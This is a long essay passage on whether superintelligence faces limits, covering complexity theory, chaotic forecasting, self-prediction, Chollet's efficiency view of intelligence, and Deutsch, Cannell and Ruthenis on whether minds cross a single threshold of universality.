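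P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that the question is still open.

Until recently, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is roughly that each extra guest multiplies the time needed for 3SAT by at least some fixed factor. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

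The improvement is very small, though. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for n variables (guests, in our example) as

2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>

The O stands for a constant factor that doesn't depend on n. The fraction log log n / √(log n) keeps shrinking towards zero, which the old hypothesis said could not happen, but it falls only by about half as n goes from a million to 10<sup>100</sup>. An older conjecture, from 1990, allows this much improvement but rules out a running time as low as 2<sup>n^0.99</sup>, for example. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the exponential time hypothesis hold almost unchanged if we assume the older conjecture instead.

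Another conjecture was disproved in the same month. It stated that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports a method that takes about n<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on 23 November of an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. According to the proofs, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for a table with n rows, far more than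 the proofs require.

We should be careful about inferring a limit on intelligence from problems that only seem hard. Chukhin notes that nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input. But the recent surprises have hardly changed what computers can do in practice.

### Good answers without perfect ones

Even a proven limit on exact solutions may matter little if approximate ones are good enough. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route that visits 24,978 places in Sweden and returns to the start. Eurasia Review reports that by June, researchers had proved that a better route could save less than a hundredth of one per cent. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the best possible took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, but a delivery company could have used the route in the meantime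 without losing anything.

Genewein and colleagues make the more general point that many limits from complexity theory apply to the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing. Some problems are hard even to approximate. Still, a machine could be much better than people at planning, design and scheduling without finding perfect solutions.

Yampolskiy suggests that if P and NP differ, better solutions to such problems will come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. This seems too strong, because a better method can find a shorter route on the same computer, and inventing such methods is a fairly clear example of intelligence.

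### Why long forecasts fail

A machine might also lack the information it needs. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this sets a low limit on some abilities, however intelligent the machine is. Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error of 0.1 °C today would grow to 3.2 °C in ten days. To be equally accurate 20 days ahead, we would have to start with an error of about 0.003 °C, because each extra ten days requires measurements 32 times as precise. Measurements a billion billion times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 120 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

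Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than guessing from past weather at the same place and time of year. Better instruments and computers can extend this limit, but not indefinitely, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow perfectly precise measurements. A chaotic system can eventually magnify even uncertainty about its atoms into uncertainty about things we can see.

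Averages are often easier to predict than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

They also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so parts of human behaviour may be impossible to predict. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They admit that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole.

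Readers of the post raised several objections. One pointed out that we not only predict the weather but also build roofs, which work in any weather. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it instead of trying to predict the whole game. Another reader said a sensible machine would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. Manipulation may not need precise prediction either, since people already manipulate one another without it.

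A further objection was that chaotic systems can be easy to steer. Small pushes grow as quickly as small errors do, so someone who measures and corrects the system often enough may be able to control it with little effort. But this works only as long as they keep intervening, and it is much harder if other people are working against them.

These objections seem right about what follows from chaos. Chaos limits how far ahead any mind can predict in detail, but we can infer much less from it about how well a mind can achieve its goals. One reader imagined a machine that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking 100 times as fast as normal. It couldn't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but it would be far more capable than we are.

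### Can an agent predict itself?

To predict the future, an agent also has to predict its own actions. Suppose a machine predicts which of two buttons you will press and shows you the prediction. If you always press the other one, the machine will always be wrong, however intelligent it is. For the same reason, you can't correctly predict your own next choice if you always respond to the prediction by doing something else. This is the argument from the halting problem again, with a person in place of the contrary program.

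Raye also argues that part of a system can't fully represent the whole, so any model that a mind has of itself must leave something out. This isn't quite right, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code, as programs that print themselves do. But unless there is a shortcut, a machine with such a description still has to run the code to find out what it will decide, and by then it has made the decision.

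Other agents cause a similar problem. If you choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, no opponent can win more than a third of the games on average, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child. But this limit applies only to such random choices. The superintelligence could still predict a great deal else about you, just as most people can predict their own breakfast even though they could change their minds.

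### Waiting for results

Genewein and colleagues list six things that could limit a superintelligence: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity and logic. Ignorance includes gaps in the evidence as well as the limits on measurement and control that make chaotic systems hard to predict.

Raye points out that some questions about cause and effect can't be settled by observation, however much data we have. For example, if coffee drinkers live longer, coffee might be good for them, or healthy people might drink more of it. Even a superintelligence with every record ever made would sometimes have to do an experiment.

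Thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. A trial that has to follow patients for four years takes four years, however quickly anyone analyses the results. Suppose a project takes one year of thinking and four years of waiting. A mind that thinks a million times as fast would still have to wait four years, so the project would finish only 20 per cent sooner. A more intelligent mind might do better by running experiments at the same time, choosing more informative ones or replacing some with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues note that simulations of organisms, economies and the weather may not be precise enough.

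Building things also takes time, energy and materials. A machine could design a better telescope in a second, but building it could still take years. Some arrangements of matter that we can describe may be impossible to make with a finite amount of energy.

Here is how these limits divide into absolute and conditional bounds:

| Limit | Absolute or conditional? |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | Absolute for signals, but smaller machines have shorter delays |
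| Landauer's limit | Conditional on temperature and on how much the machine erases |
| Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound | Conditional, since more matter allows more computing and memory |
| Halting problem and Gödel's theorem | Absolute for anything that an ordinary computer could simulate |
| Generalised chess | Absolute for how the cost of perfect play grows, conditional for the largest board a machine can manage |
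| 3SAT and similar problems | Unknown, because nobody has proved how hard they are |
| Chaos | Conditional on precision, up to an absolute limit from quantum mechanics |
| Self-prediction | Absolute for complete prediction, but not for approximate prediction |
| Real time | Conditional on how well simulations can replace experiments |
| Physical manipulation | Partly absolute, but speed is conditional on tools, energy and materials |

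The absolute limits apply to people as much as to machines, so we can't use them to work out how far above people a machine could get. We could use the conditional limits, but only once we know the machine's resources and what it is trying to do. Genewein and colleagues say that even with the full list, it isn't easy to tell, for instance, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Nothing on the list rules out a cure, but testing one could still take decades.

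## Is intelligence an efficiency that can only approach a maximum?

Most of the physical limits apply to a machine's resources, such as energy, memory and time. François Chollet argues that there is also a limit on how well any mind can use its resources. In posts on X in March 2026, which the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He said raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller, and once the ball is round enough, any further improvement is marginal. He rejected the idea that intelligence could keep growing until a future AI had an IQ of 10,000.

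A tower can always get another floor, but nothing is rounder than a perfect ball. A common measure of roundness divides the surface area of a perfect ball by that of an object with the same volume. A perfect ball scores 1 and a cube already scores 0.81, so turning a cube into a ball raises its score by only about a quarter. (It also makes the cube roll, so a modest gain in a ratio can still matter a lot.)

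Chollet wrote that smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet". He expects machines to have many advantages over people, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he doesn't count these as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from tools.

### The definition behind the ball

Chollet's comparison fits a definition that he gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program can become very good at chess because its makers built in a lot of knowledge, or because it has played millions of games, and neither shows that it learns well. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

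skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version also weights each task by how much we value it.

Generalisation difficulty depends on how far the test differs from the training. If a learner driver practises parking in one car park and takes the test there, the simplest routine that worked during practice will also pass the test, so the difficulty is zero. If the test is on a steep street in the rain, the learner has to add something to the routine, so the difficulty is higher.

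According to the blog pgpbpadilla, if two systems do equally well at the same task, the one that started with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent. The same is true of the one that needed less experience. Suppose two people start a card game with 2 units of relevant knowledge each, and reach the same skill level after 8 and 18 units of experience. We divide that level by the sum of knowledge and experience, which is 10 for the first person and 20 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at this game.

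Both terms in the numerator have upper limits. Generalisation difficulty lies between 0 and 1 by definition, and every task has what Chollet calls an optimal skill, the best that any program could do. But the ratio can still grow without limit if the denominator can shrink towards zero. It has a maximum only if mastering a task takes some minimum amount of prior knowledge and experience.

Whether there is a maximum also depends on how the definition is worded. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates it as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and built-in dispositions. If "speed" means clock time, this version has no obvious maximum, because a faster computer would raise the score. Chollet's version uses experience instead of time.

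### A case where the optimum is exact

Suppose someone has chosen one of 1,000 equally likely items, and you have to identify it by asking yes/no questions. The best method is to ask each time whether the item is in a particular half of those remaining. The 1,000 items become 500, then 250, and after about ten questions only one is left.

No mind could find a better method. Nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 patterns, too few to tell 1,000 items apart, while ten can form 1,024. A lucky player might finish sooner by guessing, but nobody's average over all 1,000 items can fall below 9.976 questions.

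| Average number of questions | Efficiency | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (asking about one item at a time) | 2% | 50 times |
| 20 | 50% | 2 times |
| 12.5 | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 100% | None |

A learner who needs 500 questions has much more room to improve than one who needs 12.5, who can become only a quarter more efficient however much brain tissue or computing power we add.

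The maximum applies to efficiency and not to the size of the problem. A perfect player needs about 20 yes-or-no questions to identify one item among a million and about 30 to identify one among a billion, and is 100 per cent efficient in both cases.

### Why evidence sets a limit

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing our minds in response to evidence. For two competing hypotheses, it is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first / probability of the evidence under the second)

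Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair, and the other half land heads three times in four. A friend takes one out, tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 1.5<sup>7</sup> × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, which is about 2.1 to 1. The probability that the coin is biased is therefore 68 per cent.

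A more intelligent mind can't learn more than this from the same ten tosses. Someone who was 90 per cent sure would risk £8 to win £1, and would lose about £1.87 per bet on average in cases like this one. More tosses would provide more evidence. If the coin landed heads 75 times in 100 tosses, the odds would be about 480,000 to 1. So the limit on what a mind can conclude depends on the evidence.

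The guessing game follows the same rule. The right item starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each answer to a question that halves the remaining items doubles that probability, so it takes about ten questions to reach certainty. A question about a single item could multiply the probability by 1,000 at once, but the answer is nearly always no, which raises the right item's probability by only about a tenth of one per cent.

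Solomonoff induction, the version of Bayes' rule that AIXI uses to make predictions, is the usual candidate for the optimal way to learn in general. Like the Legg–Hutter measure, it depends on the choice of programming language.

### Heat engines

The heat engines in Kelvin's definition of temperature have a similar limit. Carnot's theory implies that no engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work:

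maximum efficiency = 1 − T<sub>2</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>

As before, the engine takes in heat at T<sub>1</sub> and gives out waste heat at T<sub>2</sub>, both in kelvins. A power station with steam at 550 °C and cooling water at 27 °C can't be more than 64 per cent efficient. If it has reached 40 per cent, no redesign that keeps those temperatures can make it more than about 1.6 times as efficient. But its owner can double the output by building a second station, because Carnot's formula doesn't limit power.

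We can set out the comparison in two columns, as we did for boiling water:

| Heat engine | Learner |
|---|---|
| Heat goes in | Evidence goes in |
| Work comes out | Knowledge or skill comes out |
| The second law of thermodynamics limits the work from each unit of heat | Bayes' rule limits what anyone can conclude from each piece of evidence |
| The limit depends on two temperatures | The limit depends on prior knowledge and on how informative the evidence is |
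| Power has no such limit | Skills learned per hour have no such limit |

The comparison with an engine suits Chollet's claim much better than the one with boiling water. Each part of the engine has a counterpart, whereas the earlier table had empty cells where it should have explained the plateau. An engine also approaches its limit gradually, without turning into something else.

Maximum efficiency isn't always worth having, for engines or for learners. An engine could reach Carnot's limit only by running infinitely slowly, and so would deliver no power. Engineers therefore accept a lower efficiency. Similarly, if a learner would need an hour to work out the ideal question, it is quicker to ask a few extra ones.

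### Is the ball the right shape?

The blogger Alex Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height, and even that humans are close to optimal in sample efficiency. But in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* he argues that the comparison to a ball is misleading. He relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, because assumptions that help on some problems hurt on others. Our ancestors evolved to handle problems such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool, and Towell thinks the human ball is round in those directions and flat in others.

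Chollet had already accepted most of this in 2019. He cites the same theorem and says that human intellect isn't suited to most conceivable tasks. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Most people can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, and some can in three, but hardly anyone can in four. This is why Chollet's definition always refers to a particular set of tasks.

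The ball comparison can answer this objection too, if we let each of the ball's many directions stand for a kind of task. A dent would then be a kind of task that people learn badly. But this makes it harder to claim that the human ball is nearly round, because someone would have to check all the directions that matter.

The theorem limits general intelligence less than it seems to, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most of these have no pattern to learn. A machine could still learn better than people do on every problem that anyone cares about.

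Chollet says that tools can make up for our limited memory, but Towell points out that a notebook only stores things. If a person can hold about seven items in mind at once, writing down 500 doesn't let them see a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how many parts affect one another at the same time, and people with supercomputers had tried for decades to predict it without solving the problem.

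One reply is that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built. It also learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures, so its success doesn't show that it uses evidence more efficiently than a person would. It may have been able to take in far more of it. That fits Chollet's distinction between intelligence and machines' other advantages, but it also shows how much those advantages can achieve. Towell adds that people can check AlphaFold's answers but can't follow how it reached them.

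Towell also suggests that hunches are a sign of our limits. An experienced mechanic may feel that an engine is about to fail but be unable to explain why. Towell thinks that in such cases the brain has found a pattern too complex for conscious thought. This is speculative, and it may not count against Chollet, because a mechanic who acts on a good hunch has still used the evidence.

Others object to any single scale. Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, says that asking whether humans or machines are more intelligent actively harms our understanding of either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that everything we call intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though he accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful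 for research. So his limit, if it exists, applies to one thing that people mean by intelligence.

### Can better starting assumptions raise the limit?

Suppose you know that your opponent in the guessing game picks the same item half the time. If you ask about that item first, you need about 6 questions on average instead of 10. At 80 per cent efficiency you need about 7.5, which is still fewer than a perfect player needs without knowing the habit. So someone with good prior knowledge can do better than the optimum for someone without it.

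Chollet's definition deals with this by putting prior knowledge in the denominator, so you count as better informed than the other player but not more intelligent. This is consistent, but it makes the limit less useful for forecasting. A machine that remembered everything it had learned might master each new task faster than the last without becoming more intelligent in his sense.

He also divides our inborn assumptions into kinds. Some are knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects don't suddenly vanish, and a fair test has to allow for them. Others guide how we learn, such as the expectation that events have causes, and he counts these as part of intelligence itself. But he admits that the line between them is subjective, because knowledge also makes learning easier. If a machine found better assumptions about how to learn, his definition would count it as more intelligent,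 and nobody knows how much better those assumptions could get.

A defender of the limit could answer that a person's good assumptions must come from earlier experience or from evolution, which Chollet describes as a very slow way of getting information from the environment into genes. If we count all of that earlier evidence too, the limit applies to the whole process.

That seems right, but a learner can use the same lesson many times. If it takes 1,000 questions to learn a general method that saves five questions on every later problem, then after 200 problems the method has saved as many questions as it took to learn, and each further problem adds a net saving.

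### Speed, memory and copies

Suppose one learner is perfectly efficient but asks one question a minute, while another is only 80 per cent efficient but asks a million a second. In the ten minutes the first learner takes to find one item, the second finds 48 million.

Something like this has already happened. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (Lacker, 2022) discusses OpenAI Five, a program that needed 45,000 years of game time to master the video game Dota 2. If a top human player has practised for 20,000 hours, the program needed about 20,000 times as much experience. It still beat the world champions, because it could play a huge number of games at once.

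Replying to an earlier essay by Chollet, Windows on Theory's *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) similarly argued that a larger simulated population that thought faster would make discoveries sooner, since even people of average ability have made a lot of progress over 200,000 years. Noahpinion adds that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but anyone with enough money can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI.

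Chollet answers that people already extend their minds with tools and one another's help. According to Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet's earlier essay said that an individual human is "pretty much useless on its own" and that civilisation accounts for most of what people achieve. This argument has some merit, since a scientist with a computer and a library can do far more than one without.

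But people can share only what they can put into words. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, which makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Each employee there knows many small tricks that others don't, and nobody could write them all down. An AI system with enough sensors might learn these tricks by recording everything the workers do and suggesting many small experiments. Nature may also contain patterns that a machine could use but that are too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. This is speculative, but human language may be an example, since AI systems learned to use it before anyone could write down its rules.

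Chollet's better reply is that he never denied machines these advantages. He only says that they aren't intelligence. With this reply he can keep his claim about the ball, but then we can't infer from the claim how far machines could surpass people in what they achieve.

Efficiency still limits what more speed or more copies can achieve when evidence is scarce. If a thousand copies of a mind see the same ten coin tosses, they will all assign a 68 per cent probability to the coin being biased. To improve on that estimate, they would have to toss the coin again.

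### How round is the human ball?

How far a learner could surpass people depends on how efficient people already are. If they are 80 per cent efficient, no learner could be more than 1.25 times as efficient, but if they are 8 per cent efficient, one could be 12.5 times as efficient. We can't use the formula to calculate human efficiency, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute.

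Towell's evidence is that people score about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles for testing reasoning, while AI systems score much lower despite having far more data. This is out of date for the original puzzles, on which the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports an AI score of 97.5 per cent. It was never strong evidence, because people could learn from fewer examples than machines do and still be far from the maximum efficiency.

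People's skill at finding short routes is slightly better evidence, because we can compare their routes with the shortest possible ones. But it covers only one kind of task, and it doesn't show that people learned the skill from as little information as possible. In 2019 Chollet himself saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound.

His defenders can argue from particular tasks instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think that people are already close to the best possible performance in many areas, because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. We can test this prediction, unlike a general claim about roundness. But even if they are right about elections, people could still be far from the best possible performance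 in mathematics.

Noahpinion suggests that both could be true of the same person. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch. AI may eventually be much better than Tao at mathematics without ever being much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

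## Is there a threshold beyond which minds cannot differ in kind?

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that gets rounder by degrees. Other writers think that minds changed in kind once, as water does when it boils, and can now differ only in degree. On this view, a machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but it could never understand anything that people can't.

The best-known defender of this view is the physicist David Deutsch. His argument starts from computers, which do have such a threshold.

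### The threshold that computers cross

In 1936 Turing analysed what a person does when calculating by rule on paper. The person looks at one square at a time, keeps track of the stage they have reached, and follows a list of rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write in the square, the direction to move and the next stage.

For example, these instructions add one to a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. Start at the right-hand digit. If it is a 1, change it to 0, move one square to the left and repeat. If it is a 0 or a blank, change it to 1 and stop. Starting from 1011, you change the last two digits to 0 and the one before them to 1, which gives 1100. This turns eleven into twelve, and you would get it right even if you had never heard of binary.

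A machine with a different list of rules could multiply, or play chess. Turing realised that looking up a rule and following it is itself a task that rules can describe. So one machine can do the work of any other if we give it the other machine's rules along with the numbers to work on. This property is called universality, or Turing-completeness. A phone has it, apart from its limited memory, which is why it can run a new app without new parts. A simple pocket calculator lacks this property and can't put a list of names in alphabetical order, however fast it runs.

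The threshold is surprisingly low. A reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the example of Rule 110, which applies to a row of black and white cells that all update together. A cell turns white if it and both its neighbours are the same colour, or if only its left-hand neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black. With the right starting row and unlimited space, Rule 110 can run any program. A supercomputer is far faster, but Rule 110 can do every computation that a supercomputer can.

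A patient person with a pencil and enough paper is universal too, because they can follow any list of rules, including a superintelligent computer program if one is possible. Foresight Institute therefore says that, in one sense, the level of intelligence needed to work through an AI program by hand is equal in power to every other level.

### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Otherwise, he says, Rees must mean that other beings could understand something that we couldn't with any amount of help. Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained,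 which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

David Deutsch calls humans universal explainers. He guesses that any true AI would be one too, and would therefore be a person. He expects true AI to arrive in a single jump, and doesn't think chatbots would become true AIs by getting better at imitating people.

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any other being, given enough time and memory.
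2. A person with pencil and paper is a universal computer.
3. A person who can run any computation can also understand whatever another being understands.
4. So no being could understand something that people are in principle unable to understand.

To conclude that people could explain everything, Deutsch also needs the premise that everything has an explanation.

Deutsch says he proved the first step in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation, according to *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, a blog post about one of his essays. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, counts Deutsch's work on quantum computers among the "major and lasting contributions to science". The proof depends on assumptions about physics that are fairly secure. The second step is also true if we ignore limits on time, paper and patience.

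No theorem supports the third step, from computing to understanding. A person can run a program without understanding what the program understands, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without knowing the language.

One common answer to Searle is that the man, the rules and the files together understand Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. But this doesn't help Deutsch. If you worked through a superintelligence's program by hand, by the same reasoning the whole system would understand the superintelligence's thoughts. You would only be a slow part of that system, and you need not understand them yourself, just as a single neuron in your brain doesn't understand English.

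Running a program is also different from coming up with one. A laptop with only a calculator installed is a universal computer, but it will only do sums until somebody installs something else. Similarly, people can run any program they are given, but they have to invent their own explanations, and they can't wipe their brains and start again with a different program. If human brains lack some useful way of thinking, universality doesn't guarantee that we will find it. Deutsch's defenders can reply that education works a bit like installing software, and that people have invented many new ways of thinking, such as algebra and statistics. That is true, but it doesn't show that we can find every way of thinking like this.

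*Are Human Brains Universal?* makes the related point that being able to describe a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem around 1637, and a schoolchild can understand it, but nobody proved it until the 1990s. Humanity might not exist long enough to solve some other problems.

Deutsch is aware that computing and explaining are different. He says it is conceivable that there are several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that humans reached them all at once. So his third step depends heavily on the claim that the alternative is supernatural. But something can have a natural explanation that some minds can't grasp. Chimpanzees can't understand eclipses, for example, yet eclipses have a natural explanation. Deutsch could answer that chimpanzees aren't universal explainers and we are, but that would assume what he is trying to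 prove.

One of Deutsch's own examples shows another difficulty. Some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols, but with the digits 0 to 9 we can write any whole number. He sees this as a jump to universality. But to write a half, we also need a fraction bar or a decimal point. The digits alone are universal only for whole numbers, and someone who had never come across fractions might not notice that anything was missing.

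### Did it happen only once?

People who agree that there was a single threshold don't always agree on when humans crossed it. A review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab calls the emergence of the human brain "a phase transition in the history of the Earth". The physicist Michael Berry (2011), who also reviewed the book, reports that Deutsch places the start of unlimited creativity at the end of a process that began in the Enlightenment, and connects it with Gödel and Turing. People had essentially the same brains for tens of thousands of years before that. If the brain and the Enlightenment were both necessary, it is less obvious that there was only one threshold.

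The AI engineer Jacob Cannell thinks the threshold was language. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) argues against Yudkowsky's view that an AI could become vastly more intelligent than people within days or hours ("foom"). He says that in a sense this explosion has already happened, with the arrival of humans. He describes human brains as ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. Other animals die without passing on what they have learned, but people share their knowledge through language. Cannell thinks that without culture we wouldn't be much smarter than apes, and he says the transition to sharing knowledge this way "only happens once".

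In the comments he explains that language mattered so much because it let a mind learn from everyone else's experience as well as its own. He counts a person's training as about a billion seconds, or 32 years. With language, the total a mind could learn from grew with the population and with each generation. Suppose a tribe of 100 people passes on a thousandth of what each of them learns. After 1,000 generations, a child inherits 100 lifetimes' worth of experience, if none of it is repeated.

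Cannell argues that minds either pool their knowledge in this way or don't, so there is no third level to reach. But one reader pointed out that people share very little of what they know. When a great scientist or engineer dies, a lot of skill and intuition is lost. Copying a mind would preserve far more, and merging minds would go further still. If our tribe could pass on everything instead of a thousandth, the child would inherit 100,000 lifetimes of experience instead of 100.

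Cannell accepts that writing, printing and the internet each improved how people share knowledge, and that copying is a great advantage of digital minds. But he thinks that by the time machines match people, we will already have recorded most of our important knowledge. He also expects the most efficient chips to store what they learn in a form that is hard to copy. Another commenter replied that one machine could still learn to imitate another, and Cannell largely agreed.

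Other readers suggested further transitions that no animal has been through. A mind might add capacity to a brain that was nearly full, or rewire half of its visual cortex to do mathematics. It might reprogram itself, or run two versions of one of its parts and keep the better one. Another reader doubted that human history contained only one transition. People had fire, stone tools and probably language long before they had farms, and the industrial revolution seems to have started with a few new ideas and no change in genes.

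The best defence of Cannell came from a reader who distinguished new abilities from the ability to acquire them. Farming and steam power are new abilities. Language let people keep accumulating them, and there may be no further step of that kind. The distinction is reasonable, but the opposing reader answered that larger brains and better mathematics also make new abilities easier to acquire.

We know of only one such transition, but that isn't strong evidence either. Someone who had only seen ice melt might think that water changes state only once.

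A further objection is that Cannell's argument against machines leaping ahead of people seems to rule out too much. He argues that brains are already efficient and that progress is mostly smooth. If that rules out a leap by machines, it isn't clear why it didn't also rule out people leaping ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell can answer that language was an exception, but then his argument depends on there being no other exceptions.

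Cannell sees no limit to how much better larger neural networks could get at predicting the real world, because it is so much more complex than the game of Go. He expects AI to bring enormous changes, but not overnight.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis gives a different reason for believing in a single threshold. He argues that people can think about any mathematical object, and can make complicated things manageable by grouping their parts, as when we treat a crowd of traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, nothing is beyond us in principle. We can use pen and paper for anything that doesn't fit in our heads, and he considers any remaining limits only quantitative.

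He also thinks any agent in the real world needs this ability. The world is too big to fit inside a mind, and a mind can't know in advance what it will have to deal with, from chemistry to politics, so it has to be able to model anything.

One reader objected that computers became Turing-complete decades ago and didn't become intelligent. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence also requires a method of planning that can use any new idea. Animals learn whether a new fruit is good by eating it, whereas people can work out some sensible tactics for a new game from its rules before they play. Ruthenis thinks this kind of planning is all or nothing because it depends on Turing-completeness, which is also all or nothing.

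An all-or-nothing requirement doesn't rule out differences in degree among those who meet it. Playing the piano requires a piano, which you either have or don't, but pianists still range from beginners to virtuosos. Readers also doubted that animals are as limited as Ruthenis says.

It is also possible for a sharp threshold to depend on something that grows smoothly. A reader compared general intelligence to a series in which each term is a fixed multiple, r, of the one before. For example, r might be the average number of further ideas that each new idea leads to. Starting from one idea, the total is 1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + r<sup>3</sup> and so on:

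| Further ideas from each idea, r | Total number of ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The ideas eventually run out if r is below 1 but never do if r is 1 or more, so there is a difference in kind even though r can rise gradually.

A mind that had just crossed this threshold might not seem special at first. After ten rounds, counting the first idea as the first round, a mind with an r of 0.99 would have had 9.6 ideas and a mind with an r of 1.01 would have had 10.5. After 1,000 rounds, the first would have had 100 and the second about two million. So Ruthenis and his critics could both be right. The threshold may matter enormously even though nothing dramatic happens when a mind crosses it. Ruthenis himself allows for a delay, since people had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

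Minds past the threshold can still be very unequal. After 100 rounds, a mind with an r of 1.01 would have had about 170 ideas, and a mind with an r of 1.1 nearly 138,000. Ruthenis agrees that general intelligences can differ in computing power, working memory and how skilfully they direct their own thinking. He fears that a machine could get far ahead of people soon after crossing the threshold. Cannell also believes in a single threshold, but uses it to argue that no such leap will happen. We can't work out how far general intelligence goes from the threshold at which it begins.

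### Equal in principle, unequal in practice

Two universal computers can do the same things only if they have enough time and memory, and a person working with a pencil has very little of either. Someone who followed one rule per second for 16 hours a day would get through about 1.5 billion rules in 70 years, while a chip that carries out a billion steps per second would need 1.5 seconds.

Foresight Institute suggests that if a program were as intelligent as a person, running it by hand would probably be a quadrillion times too slow. Each second of the program's thinking would take about 32 million years. If the program also had to store a trillion numbers, writing them on paper, a thousand to a sheet, would make a stack about 100 kilometres high.

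Deutsch would let us use computers instead of paper, which solves the problem of speed. But the computer would then do nearly all the work, and we would have to understand its results in the time we had.

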